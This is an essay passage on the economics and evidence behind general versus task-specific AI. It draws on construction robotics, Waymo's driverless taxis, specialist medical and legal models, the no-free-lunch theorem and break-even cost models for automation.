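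Construction historian Andrew Rabeneck, in *A History of Failed Dreams*, places Katerra in a long line of attempts to industrialise building. He asks whether the industry has ever had the combined demand, secure funding, suitable regulation and acceptance by workers that factories need. No machine, however adaptable, can provide these conditions. Demand for housing rises and falls, and a builder with a van and a few tools can wait out a slump more easily than a factory, which costs money even when idle.

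### General-purpose robots

A robot that could do whatever a site needed would be valuable, because single-purpose machines leave the varied work to people and prefabrication requires a steady supply of similar buildings. The closest technology so far is the *vision-language-action model*. Developers typically start with a model trained on large numbers of images and texts, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's control. The input *x* is what the cameras see plus an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and the output *y* is the robot's next movements. Developers hope the broad training will help the robot handle objects and rooms that aren't in the recordings. Google DeepMind used this approach to build Gemini Robotics, introduced in 2025, from its Gemini models.

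The American company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in three homes not used in its training. *π0.5* (2025) reports that robots there consistently succeeded at a variety of cleaning tasks in kitchens and bedrooms. Given a general command, the model chose the steps itself, such as picking up a cup. The company has since released a successor, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents as a steerable generalist.

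*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares broadly and narrowly trained models on four household tasks, such as folding shorts and cleaning a dish. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0 succeeded about 72% of the time under familiar conditions and lost only 13 or 14 percentage points when the objects were new. ACT, a smaller system without the broad training, fell from 48% to 5%. This supports the argument for generality, since ACT had learned the tasks moderately well but could hardly do them with new objects. But two other broadly trained models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time even under familiar conditions, so broad training alone doesn't ensure good performance.

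New tasks are harder than new objects. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged about 24% on tasks it had not practised, in what appear to be simulated rooms. Its results were very uneven even on the practised tasks. It took meat off a grill every time but never fitted an object onto a square peg, and construction involves a lot of fitting things together.

The scores are improving. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a newer model, VLAct, succeeded at 92.5% of short, familiar tasks. On a longer task with unfamiliar objects, including a toy chicken, it scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without the extra training. The researchers ran each task only ten times. They also gave credit for each completed step on the longer tasks, so 82.5% doesn't mean the robot finished the whole task that often.

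The robots in these tests handled light objects indoors, where dropping one does little harm, and none worked on a building site. If a robot laid bricks with the 92.5% reliability that VLAct showed on short tasks, a day's work of 800 bricks would include 60 mistakes. A bricklayer who had to find and correct them might prefer to lay the wall without the robot.

So far, the evidence from construction favours redesigned work and better single-purpose machines over general ones. Driverless trucks, floor-marking robots and factory-made houses are already in commercial use, and each depends on people having made the work more uniform. The best evidence for general robots is their rapid improvement at household tasks and π0's advantage over ACT on unfamiliar objects. Engineering is further along, because general models can work through software without handling physical objects. The most successful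 arrangement there has been a general model that runs hand-specified programs with task-specific guidance, which doesn't fit either side of the argument very well.

On building sites, a general robot would probably first be used for the jobs that SAM100 does not do, such as building corners, smoothing joints and moving the equipment. Those jobs are small and varied, and a mason who is already there to look after the machine can do most of them.

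## Trained specialists as a third option

The machines that do best on building sites need people to prepare the work area for them, but a driverless taxi has to use the same streets as everyone else, among roadworks, cyclists and double-parked vans. Nobody has written a rule for every situation it meets. It also can't do anything except drive. According to step 4 of the argument, any task that hand-specified programs can't do requires general intelligence. If a system that learned only to drive can replace a human driver, step 4 is false for at least one difficult task.

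### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had helped separate routine from non-routine tasks, used driving as an example of what software couldn't do. Farnam Street's summary of Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage* quotes their case of a left turn across oncoming traffic, which they thought involved so many factors that "it is hard to imagine the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does. The driver has to judge the speed of each approaching car, guess whether one is slowing to let her through, and watch for anyone crossing the side road.

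Six years later Google revealed that its experimental cars were already driving on public roads. Carr concluded that computers can achieve the same ends as people by different means, and wrote that a driverless car making a left turn is following a program, which is only partly right. A typical driverless car of the 2010s found the vehicles and pedestrians around it with a neural network that engineers had trained on labelled images. Hand-written software then did much of the planning, for example by requiring a minimum gap in the traffic before a turn. Levy and Murnane had a point about rules, since nobody has written rules that turn the pixels of a camera image into "a cyclist who is about to pull out", but they were wrong to infer that computers couldn't drive.

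Rules also have trouble defining good driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) imagines a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that is correct depends on whether it endangers anyone else, and on whether the specification happens to forbid it. The paper calls correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions", which was also McCarthy's difficulty with the rowing boat. Its solution is to measure danger instead. Let X stand for the traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, and let f(X) be a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to a collision during a drive. The tester then estimates

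P(f(X) < γ)

which is the probability that the measure falls below a danger threshold γ in ordinary traffic. A company can decide whether that probability is low enough without a complete list of the exceptions.

### The curse of rarity

A driving system most needs to learn from dangerous events, which are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this rarity is the root cause of the safety problem. Traffic can vary in so many ways at once that even a huge collection of recordings contains few examples of any particular danger.

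Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, a car that recorded its surroundings ten times a second would take about 5.7 billion snapshots over that distance. A program that always predicted a safe journey would be right about nearly all of them, but it would be useless because it would never predict a crash.

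Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, report that existing methods of predicting danger tend either to be overcautious or to miss some dangerous events. They propose training in stages, with a higher share of dangerous examples at each stage. If one stage could discard 99% of the safe moments and keep all the dangerous ones, dangerous moments would be about a hundred times as common in the next stage's data.

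The 2022 paper also stated that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, but this is no longer true of at least one company's cars.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The state regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, although the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

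The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, which people don't, so IIHS researchers reviewed each crash report and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse than people, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure is based on just 555,000 miles.

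Waymo's own comparison is larger and agrees closely on injuries. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (about three instead of 58). Both comparisons leave out human driving on freeways. Neither is much use for judging deaths, because the curse of rarity makes a driving system hard to test as well as to train. American drivers kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would be expected to produce only three or four deaths.

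Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet, which Rivers (2026) puts at 4,488 cars in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and one had a collision after an officer directing it briefly disappeared from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States while it worked on a fix. Carr had listed detours and the hand signals of traffic police among the unsolved problems in 2014.

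These failures fit Brynjolfsson's claim that domain-specific technologies break down when something unexpected happens, since in both cases people had temporarily overridden the normal rules of the road. But Waymo's trouble with school buses doesn't fit it. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The situation is common and the law is clear, so a hand-written rule should work well if the car can reliably recognise the bus. Yet the school district in Austin documented 19 violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said it had fixed the problem, though Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

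People also help the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time, for a fleet that was then 3,000 cars. They answer requests for help from cars that are unsure what to do, but they don't steer, and a car can reject their answer. With 400,000 rides a week, 70 people working round the clock comes to less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including any time they spend waiting. This average doesn't show how often the cars would be stuck without help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether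 the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together, which seems right.

So a trained specialist can do most city driving, apparently more safely than people, without being able to handle everything a driver might meet. IIHS classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they need no supervision under certain conditions. Level 5, driving under all conditions, doesn't exist yet. A defender of step 4 can therefore say that nobody has automated the whole of driving. But Waymo can choose where its cars go and pull them off freeways when they have trouble there, whereas a police force can't withdraw from the calls it finds confusing.

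### What the cars borrow from general models

However, some of today's driverless cars also draw on general-purpose AI, so they are not simply a victory for narrow systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with two parts. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) and reacts quickly. The other is a vision-language model, which relates images to words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data so that it could use Gemini's knowledge of the world to make sense of rare scenes. In a later post, Waymo (2026) likewise assigns split-second control to the fast part and deliberate reasoning, which helps in rare situations, to the vision-language model.

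Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, shows a model answering whether a car may park in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. A system trained only on recordings of driving would need to see a great many parking signs to learn this, whereas a language model has already learned about weekdays and time limits. The slides also present EMMA, a research model based on Gemini. It takes camera images and a command such as "turn left" and outputs a series of points for the car to drive through, without anyone having to think up a set of rules.

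General models also help with the shortage of dangerous examples. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator by adapting Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates three-dimensional scenes. Its engineers can take a recording of a real event and have the simulator continue it with a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road. The car's software can then practise on an event that the fleet may have met only a few times.

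According to *Waymo AI*, Gravell's personal summary of the company's design, Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, and the students drive the cars. A separate component checks the driving model's output for safety, and Gravell presumes that this component isn't learned. If so, a single car combines knowledge from a general model, a specialist trained to drive and a hand-specified program that can overrule the specialist.

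It is hard to tell how much the general model contributes to safety. Waymo's researchers found roughly 80% fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, all driven before Google released Gemini in December 2023. That suggests specialist training was enough for ordinary driving in the cities where the company started, and that Gemini is more likely to matter in unusual cases.

### Jobs with too little data

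Ngo's argument for generality starts from jobs that, unlike driving, produce little data. His example is a chief executive, who has to make sense of information about customers, rivals, technology, law and colleagues, and whose decisions may take years to succeed or fail. The task-based approach would need many examples of the job done well and badly. If 500 large companies each changed their chief executive every seven years, half a century would yield about 3,600 completed terms, fewer than the number of rides Waymo's cars give in a couple of hours. An executive in 1985 also faced a different economy from one today. Ngo therefore expects a system that can do such a job to learn mostly from other tasks and to generalise from them.

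The argument is convincing about training a system directly on the whole job. It is less clear how many jobs it covers, because shortage of data, like generality, is a matter of degree. Bricklayers, nurses and structural engineers repeat most of their tasks often, and police officers answer millions of calls a year, even if the records are sparse.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has drawn a weaker conclusion from the same shortage. Suppose someone wants a system that writes Shakespearean sonnets. If there were a trillion sonnets to learn from, it would probably be best to train the system on nothing else. Shakespeare left only 154, so it makes more sense to train a model on English in general and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. The resulting system can still be one that only writes sonnets. Garfinkel points out that the argument is therefore consistent with training general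 systems and then using narrow ones. Waymo's cars now largely fit this pattern, as does the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied.

On the other hand, Garfinkel also noticed that researchers have often found it easier to build two systems that each do one task well than a single system that does both. For instance, training a program to play one Atari game was easier than training one to play them all.

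### The case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of specialists. One of the four researchers who wrote it is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. They start by denying that people are general. They argue that evolution equipped us for a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we overlook how narrow it is because we can't see what we are missing. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because the rest of us are so bad at it, and a program that beats him easily isn't particularly hard to write.

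One argument for trained specialists is that any real system has limited memory, computation and energy, and whatever it spends on one task is unavailable for another. A system that concentrates on a single task should therefore do better at it. A further argument is that markets, like natural selection, drop whatever is too costly or inaccurate for the job.

Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each, which researchers call *negative transfer*. A neural network has adjustable settings, and each training step changes them a little to reduce the error. Let g_A and g_B be the directions in which the errors on tasks A and B rise fastest, and let η be the size of the step. A training step on task A changes the error on task B by approximately

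−η (g_A · g_B)

If the two directions broadly agree, the product is positive and practice at A also improves B. If they conflict, practice at A makes B worse. Suppose one setting should be 1 for task A and −1 for task B. The best compromise is 0, which is wrong for both, while two specialists would each use the right value.

The conflict disappears if the network has a second setting and a way to identify the current task. Some large models work roughly like this, using only some of their parameters for each input. Goldfeder and colleagues treat such models as evidence for their view, because the models achieve breadth through internal specialisation. But an employer who buys one still gets a single system that can do many different tasks, and step 5 concerns what employers buy.

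Goldfeder and colleagues' best example of a trained specialist is AlphaFold. In 2020 it achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had only just worked out. Its designers structured its network for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a specialist at either task, unless it developed separate parts for the two. They accept that, as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a system like AlphaFold, but they think training it specifically on proteins will still be worthwhile.

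AlphaFold refutes step 4 as a universal claim, because it has no general intelligence and no set of hand-written rules had come close to its accuracy. But its task is unusually well defined, since the input is always a sequence, the output is always a shape, and a laboratory can check the answer. No comparable specialist exists for the call to the shop. A general AI that needed a protein's shape would probably do best to run AlphaFold, much as the engineering models run finite-element programs.

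### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Imagine a finite set of options, each with a value, and an algorithm that tries them one at a time without repeating any, using the values found so far to choose the next. A problem is a function f that assigns a value to every option. Let d be the list of values that an algorithm *a* has found after *m* tries. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

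Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. So if performance depends only on the values found, all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A clever search does no better than a blind one.

Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples. Suppose there are three kinds of emergency call, each of which either needs an ambulance or doesn't, and a system has learned that the first two kinds need one. Two possibilities remain for the third kind. If both count equally, any prediction is right in exactly one of them, so the system's experience with the first two kinds hasn't helped.

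The theorem shows that no method can be best at everything, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it fairly against definitions of general intelligence that cover every task a computer could conceivably do. It doesn't show that a specialist will beat a broad system on real work, because real problems are nothing like a random sample of possible ones. Each of the 1,048,576 kinds of police call in the earlier example either needs an ambulance or doesn't, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for sending one. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so whether a bleeding man needs an ambulance might depend on whether he is wearing a hat. A page of 3,000 characters can express at most about 2^24,000 different rules, a tiny fraction of the total. Most real tasks follow rules from that fraction, or at least rules with a lot of regularity.

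A learner therefore does better by assuming some regularity, such as that similar cases usually need similar responses. That assumption helps in medicine, driving and policing. The theorem implies that a method has to suit its problems, but it doesn't determine how wide a range of problems one method can suit. Whether a broad system loses much by its breadth depends on how much the tasks have in common and how large the system is, and researchers can only measure that loss by experiment.

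### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun in a public post in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody has. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. He also granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

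Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of generality. They argue that even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, real brains have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Human abilities probably cover only a sliver of all possible tasks, but that makes little difference to the question of jobs. People designed policing, engineering and bricklaying for other people to do. A machine that covered only the human sliver could do all three, whether or not "general" is the right word for it.

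The two sides are also closer than they appear. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new skill. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, because a system needs generic knowledge before it can specialise in many different tasks. Language models learned in this way too, though Goldfeder and colleagues prefer other designs. Goertzel measured generality by how little reprogramming a system needs when its task changes, and by that measure a system that quickly learned any useful task would be about as general as possible. The two sides still disagree about whether such a system should then split into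 separate specialists to do the work.

### Specialist and general models in three professions

Finance, medicine and law allow more direct comparisons, because developers have built language models for each. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, was much better than BloombergGPT at answering questions about companies' financial reports. But a far simpler model easily beat both at picking out names in financial documents, because its developers had trained it on labelled examples of exactly that task.

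The early medical results also favoured the general model. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2023 that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, answered 90.2% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. Such prompts are a form of adaptation, so GPT-4 didn't quite beat the specialist model unaided.

A fairer test is to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues did this in 2024 across a range of medical models and tasks. When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical version did better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. The extra medical training usually did not improve results, and negative transfer may explain some of the losses.

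Medical training can let a small model nearly match a much larger general one, and the main benefit is lower running costs. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a medical version of its small general model Gemma 3. The larger text version scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of DeepSeek R1, a general model many times its size.

The legal start-up Harvey built its own system for lawyers on top of OpenAI's models. In 2025 it reported that within a year seven newer models had outperformed the original system on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work that Harvey itself designed. It began to offer customers models from several developers. A firm that spends a year specialising a model can find that the next general model is better, at least where the work consists of reading and writing. The general models had already learned from a great deal of legal and medical text, but had learned much less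 from the web about predicting a protein's shape or steering a car.

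## What general and task-specific systems cost

A company that builds its own task-specific system pays for it before it handles any cases. Using a general model avoids most of that expense but usually costs more per case. Step 5 of the argument, that the economy will favour general AI, depends largely on whether the upfront cost or the extra cost per case is bigger. The answer varies with how much work there is and how often it changes.

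### A cost model

Suppose an employer needs a system to handle *n* cases of one task over *y* years. A task-specific system costs

F + uy + sn

where F is the fixed cost of building it, u is the yearly cost of keeping it up to date, and s is the cost of running it on one case. A general system that a developer has already built costs the employer

A + vy + pn

where A is the cost of adaptation (writing instructions, collecting examples, connecting tools or training the system further), v is the yearly upkeep of that work, and p is the price per case. Normally A is smaller than F, but p is larger than s. The two totals are equal when the number of cases is

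n* = [(F − A) + (u − v)y] / (p − s)

With fewer cases than this the general system is cheaper, and with more the task-specific one is.

Suppose a task-specific program costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per case to run, while a general system costs $10,000 to adapt and $0.05 per case to run. With these invented figures, and ignoring upkeep, the two cost the same at 190,000 / 0.049, or about 3.9 million cases.

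| Cases | Program | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,010 | $10,500 |
| 1 million | $201,000 | $60,000 |
| 3.9 million | about $204,000 | about $204,000 |
| 100 million | $300,000 | $5,010,000 |

A task-specific program for a camera that checks 20,000 cars a day would break even in 194 days, so it is the better purchase for enforcing a speed limit. A program to handle the 500 calls a year that a police force gets about escaped livestock would take more than 7,700 years to break even.

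Maintenance can raise the break-even point substantially. If the task keeps changing, as DEC's range of computers did, the task-specific program might cost $40,000 a year to maintain and the general system's instructions only $5,000. Over five years the difference is $175,000, which raises the break-even point to about 7.4 million cases.

The employer can also leave the work to people. If a person costs $30 an hour and takes four minutes per case, each case costs $2. The program becomes cheaper than people after about 100,000 cases, and the general system after about 5,100. For a task with 20,000 cases, the general system is the only automation worth buying. This is probably the best economic argument for general AI, because a complex job contains many tasks that are too small to justify a program of their own.

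However, the employer can use both systems. Suppose there are 10 million cases and the program can handle 80% of them. Using the program for those and the general system for the rest costs $318,000, compared with $510,000 for using the general system for all of them. So a firm with enough work may use a program for most of it, even where no program can do the whole task.

These sums assume that both systems do the work equally well. They leave out errors and checking, which could easily cost more than a few cents per case.

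### Developing one system or many

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made a similar comparison for the cost of developing AI. He was responding to Drexler's picture of AI services, which he took to mean that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. Barnett thought this would waste an enormous amount of computing. Developers could instead train a *foundation model*, a large model that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks.

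In his hypothetical example, building a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion per task. A developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general system and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Both approaches cost $1 trillion for one task, but for ten tasks the separate systems cost $10 trillion, while the general system and its adaptations cost $1.009 trillion.

In symbols, if G is the shared cost of the general system, it becomes cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

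N* = G / (F − A)

Barnett's figures make N* equal to 1 because he assumes that a system for one task costs as much as a general system already adapted to it. That may be roughly right for a task that requires a lot of knowledge, but a traffic light controller needs far less knowledge than a general system has. If task-specific systems cost $10 billion each and the other figures stay the same, N* is 111.

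The economy has far more than 111 tasks, so the general approach is still cheaper overall. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count 18,796 in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Spread over that many tasks, the shared $999 billion comes to about $53 million per task, while adaptation costs $1 billion per task and makes up about 95% of the total. A specialist system that costs less than the adaptation would therefore still be worth building, however many other tasks the general system can do.

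Barnett inferred that almost nothing might be automated until the general system existed, after which companies could quickly automate almost everything. But he also noted that generality increases gradually from one model to the next, which would make automation more gradual too. Expensive adaptation would spread it out further. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this adaptation the "last mile" and predicts that it will make automation slower than technical progress suggests.

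The work of adapting a general model is also easy to underestimate, because the finished product looks simple. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes Debrief, a tool used at the bank Morgan Stanley. Within a minute of a client meeting, it gives the adviser a summary, a draft email and updated records. Preparing these used to take half an hour. The tool relies on data pipelines that satisfy regulators, a system for managing the model's risks, searchable document stores and an oversight group. The paper argues that general models move complexity from the user to the organisation rather than removing it.

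If work like this raised the adaptation cost in the earlier example from $10,000 to $150,000, the break-even point would fall from 3.9 million cases to about 1 million. A regulated bank would also have to supervise a conventional program, so not all of the extra cost is specific to the general system.

### Who pays for the training

An employer that uses a general model doesn't receive a bill for its training. The developer pays that cost first, usually with investors' money, and tries to recover it through the price per case. If running the model costs r per case, the developer breaks even when

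(p − r) × (cases from all customers) = G

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model costs $5 billion to develop and four cents per case to run. If customers bring 500 billion cases before a better model replaces it, the developer has to add one cent to the price of each to recover the development cost. If they bring only 100 billion, it has to add five cents. If three developers each spent $5 billion and shared the 500 billion cases equally, each would have to add three cents.

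Competition may prevent developers from charging enough to recover their training costs. Once a model has been trained, selling it at any price above the running cost is better than not selling it. Buyers can then get general AI for less than its full cost while investors absorb the loss. Some developers also publish their models, so other companies can run them without repaying the training costs. This could last for years, but a firm that reorganises its work around a low price risks a later price rise.

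Fewer developers would make higher prices more likely. Barnett expected that only a few firms could afford the best foundation models. Brookings likewise warns that AI platforms could become natural monopolies, markets where costs depend so much on scale that only one provider survives.

Sellers of task-specific systems can also spread their fixed costs. If 100 firms share the $200,000 program, each pays $2,000, which is less than the $10,000 for adapting the general system. The program is then cheaper at any volume. Payroll software and finite-element programs are sold in roughly this way. Sellers therefore need a general system to spread a fixed cost over many tasks, but not to spread it over many buyers with the same task.

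### Which vision tasks were worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) quantifies these trade-offs for computer vision, software that interprets images. Earlier studies mostly examined whether AI could do a task, while this one also calculates whether AI would be cheaper than the people already doing it.

"Beyond AI Exposure" uses the Department of Labor's occupational database to identify 414 vision tasks in American businesses outside farming, such as checking products for defects. It surveys people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimates how much data and computing it would take to train a system to the same standard. It adds the cost of engineers and compares the total over five years with the wages the system would save.

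One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. But the study estimates that the engineering would cost $1,765,000 upfront and $242,840 a year for maintenance. That averages about $596,000 a year over five years, excluding data and computing. The bakery would need more than 200 bakers to break even.

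Svanberg and colleagues found that, for American firms acting separately, AI was worth buying for tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. With a "bare-bones" system, which assumes free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the 23% rose to 49%. Using one system per task across the whole economy would raise it to 88%.

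The bare-bones version is probably the closest to adapting today's general models, because Svanberg's group included it partly for cases where an existing foundation model already suits the task. Its assumed costs are still $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year. The bakery would need about 54 bakers to cover those costs, so fixed costs can rule out automation for small firms even when the model is free.

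The calculation behind the 88% figure assumes that each system does one task for every firm that needs it. The advantage comes from sharing a task-specific system among buyers, so the figure isn't evidence for general AI. Svanberg's group doubted that this sharing would happen quickly. Sellers have to persuade thousands of firms, which may not want to hand over their data, and a system that reads X-rays for broken bones might not work on ultrasound scans for cancer.

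They also doubted that general vision models would replace specialised ones entirely. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. Developers of general models were unlikely to have enough pictures of that company's parts to train on.

This objection has weakened since 2024. A user can now give a general model pictures and text along with a question, so the manufacturer might supply its catalogue with each photograph. The developer wouldn't need to have seen the parts before. GPT-6 Astra's results on bridge and tunnel drawings suggest that models can also read quite specialised images. The manufacturer would still have to test whether this is reliable enough for a warehouse with thousands of similar bolts.

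The 23% figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what task-specific systems could profitably do at early-2020s prices. It also depends heavily on one engineering cost, which came from an IBM time-series forecasting project that did not involve images.

### What greater accuracy costs

The 2024 study assumed that a firm either automates a task completely or leaves it to people. In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, let the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. A less accurate system is cheaper but leaves more of the task to people.

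Their model measures the work in a task by how much uncertainty someone has to remove. Suppose an inspector has to decide which of eight equally likely defects a part has. That takes three yes-or-no questions, since each can halve the possibilities. If an AI system narrows the eight down to two, only one question remains, and the system has done two thirds of the work. In general, the share of labour it saves is

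r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

Here H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system has worked on the task, and H_required is what a competent worker would leave. If the system is as good as a competent worker, r is 1 and the firm can automate the task fully.

To find out what reducing H_AI costs, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a curve of the form

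H_AI = K × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + γ)

where D is the number of training images, T is the number of training steps, M is the size of the model, and the other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. Each of the three fractions shrinks as its input grows, but more and more slowly. For a choice between two categories, b is 0.40, so ten times as many training steps reduce the middle fraction to about 40% of its previous size. Another tenfold increase reduces it to 40% of that.

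The table shows the share of labour saved under a small set-up and a larger one, which has four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size. Training the larger set-up takes roughly 100 times as much computing.

| Categories to choose from | Small set-up | Larger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |

With two categories, a hundredfold increase in computing saves only another 11% of the labour, and automating the last 9% would be even more expensive. A firm with little of this work would do better to stop early and have people do the rest. The 500-category task gains much more from the extra spending but remains far from fully automated.

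Li and colleagues combined this curve with wages and a survey of 3,778 people about the accuracy each task requires. They found that, for firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the labour cost of vision work, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

The results reverse when firms share a system. If one system did each task for the whole economy, 99.6% of the labour cost would be worth automating, and full automation would account for 95.8%. Sharing within fairly narrow industry groups brings the total to 96.7%. The paper presents partial automation as often the best arrangement in the long run, but in its figures that is mostly true of firms that can't share. When enough buyers share the cost, the last few per cent of accuracy is usually worth paying for.

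The model probably also makes partial automation look easier than it is. A person given the system's two remaining candidates may not trust them and may look at the whole part again, which would leave hardly any time saved.

The two studies cover nearly the same tasks, but the earlier one found full automation worthwhile at the firm level for 23% of the pay for vision tasks, and the later one for only 2.4%. The later figure is lower because Li and colleagues assumed higher costs, including 1,000 rounds of initial training, retraining six times a year and eight people to label each image. Neither percentage should be taken as a precise forecast, but both studies found that sharing systems across firms makes a large difference.

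Both studies also modelled systems trained for specific tasks. In the 2026 paper, inspecting a light truck involves about 20 checks, such as whether there is enough oil, and the firm pays for a separate vision system for each. A general model that could do all 20 would avoid most of that expense, so the estimates may understate what general systems could do for small firms. But it would cost more per inspection.

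### Running costs and small models

Specialised vision systems cost almost nothing to run. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that a modest processor rented at $0.34 an hour could classify about 50 million images an hour at full speed, which is less than one cent per million. If a general model cost one cent per image, classifying a million images would cost $10,000.

Language models are more expensive because they do far more computing per case. Developers usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens for what the user sent and $60 per million for what the model wrote. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 at $1.25 and $10. A customer enquiry that used 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would have cost 18 cents with GPT-4 and 1.5 cents with GPT-5. Both models are now old, but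 the difference shows how quickly prices can fall.

Lower token prices don't always reduce the cost of a case, because newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. If GPT-5 wrote 9,000 tokens of reasoning about the same enquiry, the cost would rise to 10.5 cents.

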